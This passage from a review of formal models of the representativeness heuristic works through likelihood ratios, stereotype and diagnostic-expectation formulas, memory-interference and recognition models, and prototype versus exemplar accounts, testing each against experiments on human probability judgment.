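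This is good evidence against theories in which the fallacy depends on how probable the added detail is. But it does not distinguish the likelihood ratio from plain likelihood, because a mountaineer who teaches music is also more likely to have a violin degree than one who owns an umbrella.

Doctors have made an even more striking error of this kind. The review reports that 82 internists read about a patient with anaemia and red blood cells of normal size. Two possible causes were thalassaemia trait, which typically makes the cells too small, and alcoholism, which typically makes them too large. The normal size therefore counts against each cause alone but supports the two together, since their effects could cancel out. Of the internists, 49% ranked the combination as more probable than *either* of its parts.

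People may also be better at judging evidence than at judging probability. In a study that the review describes, 200 students at University College London answered questions about themselves, such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. Their answers gave the true probability of each characteristic for men and women, and showed how much learning a student's sex changed that probability. Other students judged both quantities for 56 arguments, then did so again about a week later. Their judgments of the change were more accurate and more consistent over time than their judgments of probability, and predicted the direction of the errors in their probability judgments.

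This result bears on the condition that people not judge representativeness from impressions of frequency. If people can sense how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis without first estimating two likelihoods, the likelihood ratio can describe what they sense without making the explanation circular. But the study does not show how they do this, and knowing that more men than women like cigars is itself knowledge about frequencies.

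### Objections to the confirmation account

Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, pointed out that music lessons are relevant to a conversation about a violinist, while an umbrella is not. In two experiments, they and a coauthor made the added detail relevant without changing how probable it was or how strongly the evidence supported it, and people committed the fallacy more often. The contrast between music lessons and umbrellas may therefore be partly due to relevance, as well as to confirmation.

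If confirmation drives the fallacy, people who see stronger support should commit it more often. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, asked 80 students and university staff to judge probability and support in five scenarios. In the three that included evidence about a person, such as Linda's description, perceived support for the added detail did not significantly predict who committed the fallacy. In the other two, one analysis found the expected relation, but in a simpler analysis it fell just short of statistical significance. On average, participants thought the added detail had support in all five scenarios, so the study is more informative about whether stronger support increases the error than about whether having some support, rather than none, increases it.

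In *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012), Schupbach reported three further experiments and concluded that the conditions Crupi and colleagues had identified were at best weak causes of the fallacy. Crupi and Tentori disputed this interpretation and replied with new data.

*A problem for confirmation theoretic accounts of the conjunction fallacy* (Jönsson and Assarsson, 2016) describes a case that the account seems unable to cover. People judge "all sofas have backrests" to be more probable than "all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". The first statement can't be more probable, because it implies the second. But the problem supplies no evidence that could confirm either statement, and Jönsson and Assarsson found no satisfactory way to add some.

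Finally, Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, objected that the account predicts only the direction of the effect. Their own model uses the mathematics of quantum theory and assumes that people consider statements one at a time, in an order that affects their answer. For the violinist, it gives probabilities of 6% for a mountaineer who gives music lessons, 5% for a mountaineer and 4% for a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. They acknowledged that they needed more assumptions to fit the result. Still, another theory can produce the same pattern, so the pattern is not enough to show that people assess confirmation.

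### Dice, tennis and longer sequences

The ratio can reproduce several judgments about outcomes that a likelihood cannot. Suppose people compared Tversky and Kahneman's die, which has four green faces and two red ones, with a die with the colours reversed. Each green is twice as likely with the actual die as with the reversed one, and each red is half as likely, so the ratios are 1/4 for GRGRRR, 1/8 for RGRRR and 1/16 for GRRRRR. Most people ranked the sequences in this order.

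The tennis problem has a similar solution. Suppose that Borg loses the first set of a final 20% of the time and still wins half of those matches, while an average finalist loses the first set 50% of the time and wins a fifth of those matches. The ratio of Borg's probability of losing the first set to the average finalist's is then 0.4. Losing the first set and winning the match has a probability of 10% for both players, so its ratio is 1, which makes it the more representative outcome. When the hypothesis is the player rather than the result of the match, the ratio reproduces this error but the likelihood does not.

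Length alone also no longer makes a sequence less representative. With the three coins from the earlier example, HH has an R of −1.00 for the fair coin, while HHTHT has an R of 0.59.

### Choosing the alternatives

The result in each example depends on a comparison that nobody mentioned to the participants. If people compared the green and red die with one that has five green faces and one red, the ratio would rank the three sequences in the reverse order. Researchers can therefore choose the alternatives after seeing people's answers, much as Gigerenzer complained they could choose features.

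They can also choose the priors. Suppose Steve's district has 100 librarians, 2,000 farmers and 100 archivists, and that his description fits half of the librarians, half of the archivists and a tenth of the farmers. The likelihood ratio for librarian is 4.2. If there are 100 farmers and 2,000 archivists instead, the ratio falls to 1.04, although the description still fits half of the librarians. Doubling the number of librarians would not change the ratio.

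This prediction is unusual because people who judge by the ratio should ignore how common librarians are but respond to how common farmers are relative to archivists. The verbal account predicts that neither number affects resemblance, so an experiment that varied both would distinguish the two accounts.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths limited their choice of hypotheses in the coin test to the four processes they had asked participants about. For the widgets and mammals, they used all normal distributions, and Abbott and colleagues used the whole database of images. These choices are reasonable and explicit, which improves on the verbal account, but the researchers did not show that people had the same alternatives in mind. One of the four processes in the coin test was a coin that always alternates, which is partly why alternations affected the ratio. If participants had not been asked about that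 coin, the modeller would have to explain why they would think of it.

Experimenters could state the alternatives, for example by telling one group that the biased coins favour heads and another that they favour tails. If ratings of HHHHH as an example of a fair coin's output then failed to change as the formula predicts, it should not be possible to explain the failure by assuming that participants had other alternatives in mind.

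Even with the alternatives fixed, a formula made only of likelihoods and priors may not fully account for how strongly people think evidence supports a hypothesis. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007), in *Determinants of confirmation*, found that these judgments sometimes depend on more than the probabilities involved.

### Failures that remain

Sample size affects the ratio but barely affects people's answers. Suppose 60% of the babies in a sample are boys, and the hypothesis that half of all babies are boys is compared with the alternative that 60% are. With the share of boys fixed, R is proportional to the number of births, so it is −0.30 for 15 births and −0.91 for 45. For any single alternative, there is only one share of boys at which sample size doesn't affect R, but people neglected sample size across a range of shares.

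The ratio also gives the same extreme numerical predictions as the likelihood. When someone predicts a student's grade from a test score, the overall probability of the score, P(score), is the same for every grade under consideration, so dividing by it does not change which grade comes out highest. Changing the priors of the grades does not affect the prediction either.

The ratio also cannot rank members of a category by how representative they are. Every chicken is a bird, so P(chicken|not bird) is 0 and the ratio is infinite. The same is true of robins and penguins, so all three count as perfect examples of a bird. A chicken is also infinitely representative of animals, so the formula cannot explain why it seems a better example of an animal than of a bird. A modeller can avoid the infinities by using features such as size and song as the data, but then has to choose the features, as with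 similarity.

As an account of probability judgments, the ratio has the same problem as likelihood in the engineers and lawyers study. R is 0 both for Dick and for the man without a description, but people judged the two differently.

The ratio also has a problem that likelihood does not, because adding an irrelevant statement to a hypothesis that the evidence disconfirms can raise the ratio. Crupi and Tentori (2010) described this result as a new paradox in *Irrelevant Conjunction*. Suppose Jack comes from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and his description fits 2% of engineers and 0.5% of lawyers. The likelihood ratio for "lawyer" is 0.25. Suppose also that half of the lawyers were born on even-numbered days, and that birthdays have nothing to do with the description. The likelihood for "lawyer born on an even-numbered day" is still 0.5%, but the alternatives now include the other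 35 lawyers, who rarely fit the description either. The average likelihood among the alternatives therefore falls from 2% to about 1.2%, and the ratio rises to 0.42. By this measure, Jack is more representative of lawyers born on even-numbered days than of lawyers.

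## Ratios between groups and distorted beliefs in economics

Economists have used almost the same ratio as Tenenbaum and Griffiths to explain people's beliefs about groups. They study cases in which people know the group and have to judge how common a trait is within it, such as what share of Irish people have red hair.

The approach began with *What Comes to Mind*, a 2010 paper by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, extended it to beliefs about social groups. Both papers turn Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 remark about diagnostic attributes into a definition. The representativeness of a trait t for a group G, relative to a comparison group C, is

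R = P(t|G) / P(t|C)

Red hair is representative of the Irish because it is much more common among them than among other people, although only about 10% of Irish people have it.

If the group is the hypothesis and the trait is the data, R is Tenenbaum and Griffiths's ratio before they take its logarithm. But the correct answer to the question about hair is just the numerator, P(t|G). People answering that question are therefore estimating a likelihood, and the ratio describes how their estimates are wrong.

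### From a ratio to a belief

In the model, people have the true frequencies in memory, but representative traits come to mind more easily and so receive too much weight. Bordalo and colleagues give several ways to express this. The most convenient one multiplies the true frequency by a power of the ratio:

believed P(t|G) = P(t|G) × R^θ / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all the traits, so that the believed frequencies add up to 1. The exponent θ (theta) measures how strongly representativeness distorts the belief. When θ is 0, the belief is correct.

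Suppose that 10% of Irish people have red hair, 40% light hair and 50% dark hair, and that the figures for other Europeans are 2.5%, 37.5% and 60%. (Apart from the 10%, these numbers are invented.)

| Hair | Irish | Other Europeans | Ratio | Believed share of Irish, θ = 0.5 | Believed share of Irish, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 2.5% | 4 | 18.7% | 32.2% |
| Light | 40% | 37.5% | 1.07 | 38.6% | 34.3% |
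| Dark | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 42.7% | 33.5% |

With θ at 0.5, the product for red hair is 0.10 × √4, or 0.20. The three products add up to 1.07, so the believed share of red hair among the Irish is 0.20/1.07, or 18.7%. The same calculation for other Europeans, with the Irish as the comparison group, gives a believed share of 1.2%, below the true share of 2.5%. The believed difference between the groups is therefore 17.5 percentage points, compared with a real difference of 7.5.

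If people compare the Irish with the Scots instead, their belief about Irish hair colour changes, even though the actual shares stay the same. Suppose that 12.5% of Scots have red hair, 37.5% light hair and 50% dark hair. The ratio for red hair is now 0.8, and the believed share of red-haired Irish people falls to 8.9%, slightly below the true share.

Bordalo and colleagues say that such stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate real differences. They prove this for traits with a natural order, such as income or test scores. If the ratio of one group's frequency to the other's rises all the way up the scale, people in the model overestimate the first group's average and underestimate the second's. In 2013, for example, men averaged 531 and women 499 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect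 score. The model predicts that people will overestimate the difference between the averages because high scores are representative of men.

Errors can be especially large when two groups are similar, because they then share their most common trait, and the trait that distinguishes them may be rare. Florida has a larger share of people over 65 than the rest of the United States, so old age is representative of Floridians. But only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the country as a whole.

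In Gennaioli and Shleifer's 2010 version, which has no θ, people recall only the few most representative types and give the others no weight. This can produce the conjunction fallacy. In the earlier example, Linda's description fits 38 bank tellers, of whom 20 are feminists and 18 are not. Suppose 80% of the women in other jobs who fit the description are feminists. Non-feminists then make up 47% of the bank tellers who fit but only 20% of the other women who fit, so the representative bank teller is not a feminist. Someone who thinks only of this type counts 18 women as bank tellers but 20 as feminist bank tellers.

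### What the formula does to base rates

Bordalo and colleagues also use the model to explain base-rate neglect. In their example, 5% of people have a disease, and 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy test positive. The group is the people who test positive, and sickness is 88 times as common among them as in the comparison group, those who test negative. By Bayes' rule, 49% of those who test positive are sick, but with θ at 0.5 the formula raises the believed share to 93%. For those who test negative, it lowers the share from 0.55% to 0.04%, a much less noticeable mistake.

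This differs from ignoring the base rate. A negative result is 9.5 times as common among the healthy as among the sick, so a person who used only the likelihoods would put the probability of being healthy at about 90%. That is lower than the 95% before the test, even though a negative result should raise the probability. The group-ratio formula never moves a belief in the wrong direction. Bordalo and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the difference.

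However, the formula does not explain the answers about engineers and lawyers. Let the group be the men who fit Jack's description, and let the comparison be the men in the same sample who do not fit it. The formula then becomes

judged odds = prior odds × L × (L / L′)^θ

where L is the likelihood ratio for fitting the description and L′ is the likelihood ratio for not fitting it. The prior odds keep their full weight whatever θ is. Moving from 30 engineers to 70 should therefore change the judged odds as much as Bayes' rule requires, but people's answers changed far less. For Dick, L and L′ are both 1, so the formula gives the base rate, which people neglected. The formula makes people overweight the evidence, which makes the base rate *relatively* less important. It does not make them insensitive to the base rate.

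### T-shirts and political parties

Bordalo and colleagues tested whether changing the comparison group changes beliefs. In one experiment, 301 people looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in coloured T-shirts. In the control condition, 13 members of each group wore purple and 12 wore green. In the other condition, 12 boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green. The experimenters varied the colours' roles. After a few unrelated questions, participants said which colour was the most common in each group and estimated the numbers, and they were paid for accuracy.

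In the control condition, 35% of participants thought the rarer colour was the most common, compared with 46% when it was representative. On average, participants thought they had seen 0.54 more shirts of the common colour than of the rarer one in the control condition, and 0.72 fewer when the rarer colour was representative. In both conditions, they had actually seen one more. Bordalo and colleagues ran several similar experiments with unordered types like these colours, and the effect was in the predicted direction in five of six samples, with 741 people in total.

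These results support the claim that the comparison matters, but they do not fit the formula with θ. No boy wore green, so the ratio for green was infinite, and any θ above 0 implies that people would think *all* the girls wore green. Their estimates changed by less than two shirts. A usable version of the formula needs some limit on how far a trait's absence from the comparison group can distort a belief.

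Bordalo and colleagues also analysed two surveys of American political attitudes. People exaggerated the average differences between Democrats and Republicans, and exaggerated them more on issues where the extreme positions were more representative of a party. This analysis applies the model to real stereotypes, but the comparison groups were not randomly assigned.

Heterodox Academy describes an experiment on party stereotypes that came closer to manipulating representativeness directly. Some participants received a bonus for remembering what share of American adults belonged to two groups stereotypically linked with a party, while others received one for remembering what share of those groups belonged to the party. The second kind of information led to the most biased beliefs about the party's membership.

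But people in the second condition may simply have reported the share they had memorised. They had learned P(party|group), and the question asked for P(group|party), so the result may be another case of the inverse fallacy. The two explanations are hard to separate in general, because the odds that a person with a trait belongs to G and not to C are

R × (size of G / size of C)

Ranking traits by R is therefore the same as ranking them by how strongly they indicate membership of the group. Bordalo and colleagues reply that, in the case of red hair, people cannot simply be reporting the reversed probability, which is the share of red-haired people who are Irish. The Irish are such a small part of the world's population that this share is low, and anyone who reported it would give too low an answer. This is a good argument against people reporting the reversed probability itself, but they could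 still be comparing reversed probabilities for different hair colours.

### Interference in recall

The ratio does not explain why people are influenced by a group they weren't asked about. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues propose that the cause is interference, in which some memories make others harder to retrieve. Dark hair is common among Spaniards and Italians, so thinking of dark hair brings them to mind and makes it harder to recall dark-haired Irish people. Red hair is less common in other groups, so there is less interference when recalling red-haired Irish people.

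They took their measure of similarity from Tversky's 1977 model, in which two things are more alike when they share more features and when each has fewer features that the other lacks. Let d be the cue, such as "Irish", and h the hypothesis, such as "red-haired". Their similarity is

S(d,h) = α f(P(d and h)) − β f(P(d and not h)) − γ f(P(not d and h))

Here f is any increasing function, and α, β and γ are weights. The γ term represents interference from red-haired people who are not Irish. The probability of recalling a hypothesis is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all hypotheses. People estimate each hypothesis's probability by how often it comes to mind. This answers part of Gigerenzer's complaint that nobody had connected the heuristic with an exact model of similarity.

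Bordalo and colleagues set β to 0 and let f(x) be the logarithm of c + x, where c is a small constant that limits the effect of traits absent from the comparison group. If c is 0 and α equals 1 + γ, the result is the group-ratio formula with γ in place of θ.

They tested the account with coloured images, so that participants had no stereotypes to draw on. Everyone saw 25 numbers, 10 of them orange and 15 blue, mixed with 25 other images. Participants then judged the likely colour of a number drawn at random, for which the correct answer was always blue, and estimated how many numbers of each colour they had seen.

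In the first study, 790 people in Cologne and Milan saw either grey shapes or blue words as the other images. The second study replaced some of the blue words with orange ones. In the third, the orange numbers and the blue words were large and the blue numbers were small, so the large numbers were exactly the orange ones. Some participants judged a number's colour and others its size.

| Study | Condition | Share who thought "orange" (or "large") more likely |
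|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 grey shapes | 31% |
| 1 | 25 blue words | 52% |
| 2, online | No orange words | 54% |
| 2, online | 22 orange words | 31% |
| 3 | Asked about colour | 40% |
| 3 | Asked about size | 17% |

In the first study, blue words caused the median number of blue numbers that people recalled to fall by two, but did not change the number of orange ones. The median estimate of the probability of orange rose from 43% to 50%, while the true probability was 40%. The third study is the most informative about memory because everyone had seen the same images. The difference must therefore have arisen when people answered the question rather than when they looked at the images.

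Bordalo and colleagues estimated α at 0.66, γ at 0.07 and c at 0.01. The estimate of γ was significantly above zero, and the model predicted the results of other conditions fairly well. But the special case that yields the group-ratio formula would need α to be 1.07, not 0.66. An α below 1 pulls all estimates towards equality, which is why the model predicts an estimate of about 44% for orange even with grey shapes, where there is no interference between colours.

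In another experiment, Bordalo and colleagues varied the number of blue words from 5 to 125. The more blue words there were, the more common people thought orange numbers were. The memory model predicts this because it uses the number of blue words relative to all the images. The group-ratio formula does not, because it uses only the proportion of words that are blue, which was always 100%.

Mild underweighting of the base rate would produce very similar answers in the first study. Treat the colour as the hypothesis and "it is a number" as the data. With blue words, all 10 orange images and 15 of the 40 blue ones were numbers, so the likelihood ratio for orange is 2.67 and the prior odds are 1 to 4. Grether's rule, with a weight of 1 on the evidence and 0.7 on the base rate, gives 50%. With grey shapes it gives 43%. Both equal the median answers. For the size question in the third study,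 it gives 34%, and the median was about 35%. (For the colour question, both this rule and the calibrated memory model give about 50%, and the median was nearer 40%.)

Bordalo and colleagues reject explanations based on reversed probabilities, partly because complete neglect of the base rate would make people favour orange however few of the numbers were orange. That objection does not apply to mild underweighting. They also object that underweighting can move beliefs in the wrong direction when the prior is strong, but acknowledge that their experiments did not test this. The results with images do establish that irrelevant items affect both recall and judgments of probability. Interference plausibly explains this, though the answers themselves could also come from a rule about base rates.

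The account also conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 condition about impressions of frequency, because similarity in this model depends entirely on how often things have occurred together. These frequencies affect what people recall, but people do not have to estimate them consciously.

It also covers only part of the original heuristic. In a working-paper version of *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2019) excluded the gambler's fallacy and the law of small numbers. They wrote that these errors depend on a different notion of representativeness, in which people compare an outcome with their idea of the process that generates it.

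### Seeing new evidence as representative

Comparing groups can also affect how people perceive an individual. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) studied this in *Seeing What Is Representative* by having 241 people each make 75 guesses about fictitious members of two groups. Every member had a value between 0 and 100. The average was 60 in the orange group and 40 in the green group, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and participants could see these distributions throughout.

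In the main condition, participants first learned a person's group. They then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots equaled the person's value. Participants didn't have time to count them, so they had only a rough impression to combine with what they knew about the group. After each guess, they saw the true value.

Esponda and colleagues applied the group-ratio formula to the impression instead of the group's distribution. This predicts that people will see more dots than there are for a member of the orange group and fewer for a member of the green group. The other conditions removed a part of the task that this explanation requires.

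| Condition | Average error, green group | Average error, orange group |
|---|---|---|
| Group first, then dots | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Dots first, then group | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Only one group throughout | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Group never revealed | −0.3 | −0.1 |

These figures come from the second half of the session, when participants were well practiced. Only the errors in the first row differ significantly from zero. In these rounds, the bias appeared only when there was a second group for comparison and people knew the group before they saw the dots. If people had misremembered the groups, the bias should have appeared in either order. Some bias appeared in the early rounds when the dots came first, so memory may have had a smaller, temporary effect.

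The size of the bias implies a θ of about 0.25. This is a small distortion, but it noticeably affected how people treated the two groups. When two people had the same true value, the guess for the orange one was about 7 points higher on average. Roughly half of this difference came from giving some weight to the group's average, which is reasonable when the impression is unreliable, and the other half came from the bias.

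Base-rate neglect also appeared in every condition, including those without the bias. In the main condition, participants gave the group's average a weight of 0.16 to 0.20, when the best weight was about 0.44. They underweighted it by similar amounts when they saw the dots first or knew of only one group. A comparison between groups therefore cannot be the general cause of base-rate neglect. This conclusion agrees with what the formula implies for engineers and lawyers.

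### Diagnostic expectations

In *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2018), Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer applied the formula to forecasts. The possible futures given today's news replace the group, and the futures expected without that news replace the comparison group. People then overweight the futures that the news has made more probable.

If both sets of possibilities follow normal distributions with the same variance, the formula shifts the average and leaves the variance unchanged:

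diagnostic forecast = correct forecast + θ × (correct forecast − forecast before the news)

Suppose a company's growth was at its long-run average last year and is 10 points above it this year. Growth has a persistence (ρ) of 0.8, meaning that 80% of any departure from the average carries over to the next year, apart from new random shocks. The correct forecast for next year is 8 points above average, up from 0 before this year's news. With θ at 0.5, people expect 12. If no new shock occurs, growth will be 8, which will disappoint them. Their next forecast will then be correct, at 6.4, because there has been no further news, so their excess optimism will have disappeared without anything bad happening to the company.

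Economists have used this mechanism to explain booms and reversals in credit, investment and share prices. A 1996 study by Rafael La Porta, described in *Associative learning and representativeness* (Kahana, Paron and Wachter, 2025), reported a finding that fits it. Shares in the companies for which analysts forecast the highest long-term growth later performed poorly, and standard measures of risk did not explain why.

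A controlled experiment gave a less favourable result. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) asked people to forecast random series with different levels of persistence. People overreacted to the latest value, and more so when the series was less persistent. Diagnostic expectations predict a different pattern. Overreaction can be measured by how much the forecast for the next period changes when the latest value is one point higher. This change should equal ρ, the persistence of the series, but the diagnostic formula gives ρ + θρ(1 − ρ²), since 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in the latest value that comes from new shocks.

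| Persistence (ρ) | Correct response | Diagnostic forecast, θ = 0.5 | Overreaction under the formula | Overreaction if people repeat the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

When ρ is 0, the latest value does not help predict the next one, so the correct forecast does not change. The formula then predicts no overreaction for any θ, because θ multiplies zero. But Afrouzi and colleagues found the strongest overreaction in this case.

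The last column shows what would happen if people predicted by matching, as Kahneman and Tversky described in 1973. Someone who expects the latest value to recur will overreact most when persistence is lowest. People do not match completely, but the verbal account, unlike the formula, correctly predicts that they overreact more when persistence is lower.

Afrouzi and colleagues also found more overreaction at longer horizons, whereas in the formula the overreaction is multiplied by ρ, and so shrinks, with every extra period. They explain both results by the effort needed to process past information. The latest value is already in mind and older ones take effort to use, so people give the latest one too much weight when they estimate the long-run average. An error in that average matters most for series that return to it quickly and for forecasts far ahead.

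### Recognition instead of recall

Kahana and colleagues call diagnostic expectations "ad hoc" because the model assumes the distortion it is meant to explain. They derive similar patterns from research on recognition, in which people judge whether two things belong together without having to recall either.

In their model, a person stores each item along with its context, the state of mind in which the person experienced it. The cue "number" brings back the contexts of all the numbers, and "orange" brings back the contexts of all the orange items. The more these two sets of contexts overlap, the more probable it seems that a number is orange. The strength of the match is

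P(h and d) / √(P(h) × P(d))

In the experiment with blue words, 10 of the 10 orange items and 15 of the 40 blue items were numbers. The match with "number" is 10/√(10 × 25), or 0.63, for orange and 15/√(40 × 25), or 0.47, for blue, so a number seems more likely to be orange. When grey shapes replace the blue words, only 15 items are blue, and the match for blue rises to 0.77, so blue seems more likely. Replacing six or more of the blue words with orange ones should also make blue seem more likely.

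The formula has no γ or θ to estimate. To explain why people disagree, Kahana and colleagues added random noise and fitted its size to the data. The fit is uneven, though they describe it as excellent. With their estimate, about 44% of people should choose orange after seeing grey shapes (31% did) and 58% after seeing blue words (52% did).

Their result is closer to the older work on base rates than it looks. For a given cue, P(d) is the same for every hypothesis, and P(h and d) is P(d|h) × P(h). The strength of the match is therefore proportional to

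P(d|h) × √P(h)

This is Grether's rule with a weight of 1 on the evidence and one half on the base rate. The model offers a possible reason why people underweight base rates, which the group-ratio formula does not. Suppose, in an example like that of Tom W., that there are 7 computer science students, all of whom fit the sketch, and 20 humanities students, 10 of whom fit it. A student who fits the sketch is more likely to be in humanities, by 10 to 7. But the matches are proportional to 7/√7, or 2.6, for computer science and 10/√20, or 2.2, for humanities, so computer science seems more probable.

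The same model produces the conjunction fallacy in a different way. Kahana and colleagues use Tversky and Kahneman's Bill, the dull accountant who might play jazz. They assume that the phrase "an accountant who plays jazz" retrieves the contexts of accountants and jazz players together. In their simplest example, Bill's match is 0.71 with "accountant", 0.58 with the combination and 0 with "plays jazz". Most people ranked the descriptions in this order. The combination matches Bill better than "plays jazz" does because the word "accountant" retrieves something relevant to him, even if the person has never met an accountant who plays jazz.

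A medical problem shows the limits of the approach. Researchers asked medical professionals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill, but the most common answer was 95%. Kahana and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts an answer that is too high but still below 50%. They suggest that the 5% in the question prompted people to answer 95%.

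The mathematics also fixes the weight at one half, which makes the model easy to test on other problems. This weight is well above the 0.12 implied by the answers about engineers and lawyers, and somewhat below the relative weight of 0.66 for rested participants in Dickinson and Drummond's experiment with bingo cages.

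## Similarity to prototypes and remembered examples

Most researchers who gave representativeness a formula started from probability theory and checked whether the result matched people's judgments of fit. Kahneman and Tversky's own wording suggests starting instead with an exact measure of similarity and a rule for turning it into a probability. Psychologists who study categorisation, or how people learn to sort things into classes, already had such measures. Nilsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003), in *From Prototypes to Exemplars*, used one to predict probability judgments.

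Suppose that a person describes each case by a list of features, each with the value 1 or 0. The multiplicative rule, which Medin and Schaffer introduced in 1978, compares two cases feature by feature. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores *s*, a number between 0 and 1. The similarity of a new case t to another case x is the product of the scores:

S(t,x) = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_D, where dⱼ = 1 if feature j matches and s if it does not

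When s is 0.1, the cases 1110 and 1111 have a similarity of 0.1, because they differ in one feature. The cases 1110 and 0000 differ in three, so their similarity is 0.1³, or 0.001. *Experience and Pseudo-Experience* (Olsson and Juslin, 2002) explains the mismatch value s in terms of attention. A difference in one feature hardly matters if s for that feature is close to 1, but it is enough to make two cases seem unrelated if s is close to 0.

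The rule compares two cases, but a question about probability concerns a whole category. A person therefore needs something to represent the category. In the prototype model, this is a single summary with the category's most common features. With P_A and P_B as the two prototypes, the judged probability that t belongs to category A is

p(A) = S(t,P_A) / [S(t,P_A) + S(t,P_B)]

In the exemplar model, the person compares the new case with every remembered case and adds up the similarities:

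p(A) = (sum of S(t,x) over remembered cases in A) / (sum of S(t,x) over all remembered cases)

The exemplar model is a simplified version of PROBEX ("probabilities from exemplars"), which Juslin and Persson developed. Nilsson and colleagues treated the prototype model as the representativeness heuristic and the exemplar model as its rival, although both depend on similarity.

Only the exemplar model is sensitive to how often cases have occurred. Each remembered case adds to the sum for its category, so seeing twice as many cases of A makes A's sum about twice as large. A prototype is a single item however many cases it summarises. Frequency affects which features it includes, but with those features fixed, the size of the category makes no difference. The prototype model therefore implies complete neglect of the base rate.

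### Dangerous insects

Nilsson and colleagues tested the two models with 30 students, who judged 240 drawings of an invented insect called the Deathbug. The insects differed in the length of their legs and nose, the spots on the front of the body, and the pattern on the back. For each drawing, the students decided whether the insect was dangerous, rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, and then learned the right answer. Their pay depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

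The 240 trials consisted of four blocks of 60, with 30 dangerous insects (category A) and 30 harmless ones (category B) in each block. The prototypes, 1111 for A and 0000 for B, each appeared 14 times per block. Two critical insects were each close to one category's prototype but more common in the other category. The insect 1110 differs from A's prototype in only one feature, but five of the six such insects in each block were in B. Similarly, 1000 differs from B's prototype in only one feature, but five of the six in each block were in A.

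With s at 0.1, the similarity of 1110 is 0.1 to A's prototype and 0.001 to B's. The prototype model therefore gives a probability of 0.1/0.101, or 0.99, that 1110 belongs to A. The exemplar model compares 1110 with all 60 insects in a block.

| Features that differ from 1110 | Similarity | Insects in A | Added to A's sum | Insects in B | Added to B's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
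| 1 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 13 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 15 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.0006 |
| Total | | 30 | 2.631 | 30 | 5.146 |

The probability of A is 2.631/(2.631 + 5.146), or 0.34. This is above the true share of one in six because the 14 insects at A's prototype are similar enough to influence it. If B's insects had all appeared twice as often, the exemplar model would give 0.20 and the prototype model would still give 0.99. For 1000, the exemplar model gives 0.66 and the prototype model gives 0.01.

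Nilsson and colleagues subtracted the students' average judgment of 1000 from that of 1110 to see which model fitted better. A positive difference favours the prototype model over the exemplar model, and a negative one does the opposite. The difference was positive in the first block and fell with training. By the last block, most students seemed to be judging by the insects they remembered.

That result came from the half of the students who saw the same 12 drawings repeatedly. The other half had a harder version, in which the colours came in several shades and each insect was randomly rotated and spray-painted, so no picture recurred. Most of this group still seemed to be using prototypes in the last block. They had also learned less, which Nilsson and colleagues thought was why the change came later.

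The data from all 12 feature combinations give weaker evidence for a change of method. Nilsson and colleagues fitted both models to each student's answers and compared the average errors. The exemplar model fitted better in every block except the first block of the harder version, though the trend was again towards exemplars. Training and difficulty both significantly affected the relative fit, but the two groups did not change at significantly different rates (p = 0.12).

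A high mismatch value, s, might explain why early judgments of the critical insects supported the prototype model while the overall fit mostly did not. Nilsson and colleagues noted that the models make opposite predictions only if s is below 0.3. With s at 0.5, the exemplar model gives 1110 a 0.58 probability of belonging to A and the prototype model gives it 0.80, so both predict A. A high s means that the insects are hard to tell apart, as they may be for students who have just started seeing them. The students could then have relied on remembered cases from the beginning and gradually learned to distinguish the insects. Nilsson and colleagues also mentioned that a more elaborate exemplar model might account for the early judgments, and that other researchers had found a shift from simple rules to exemplars.

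Responses to the critical insects also do not show whether a person judged by similarity or by likelihood. Each feature has the value 1 in 23 of the 30 insects in A and in 7 of the 30 in B. Suppose a student learned these shares perfectly but treated the features as independent. The likelihood of 1110 would then be (23/30)³ × (7/30) for A and (7/30)³ × (23/30) for B. The first is (23/7)², or about 10.8, times the second, so the student would give A a probability of 92%. Although this student compared likelihoods, the answer could not be distinguished from one based on similarity to a prototype.

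### Judging from a few remembered cases

A mental shortcut based on remembered cases need not compare a new case with all of them. *Fast and Frugal Use of Cue Direction in States of Limited Knowledge* (Persson and Juslin, 2000) describes the full version of PROBEX, in which a person retrieves cases one at a time, with the more similar ones tending to come first. After each case, the person updates an estimate, which is the average of the outcomes retrieved so far, weighted by similarity, and stops when the latest case changes it by less than a set proportion.

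Persson and Juslin tested this on a task Gigerenzer had used, deciding which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They gave the algorithm nine facts about each city, such as whether it was a state capital, and the populations of between 2 and 80 of the 83 cities. It then had to compare the remaining cities. They repeated the test with 1,000 random selections of cities for each number of known populations. Of the methods that had to learn which facts indicate a large city, PROBEX did best overall.

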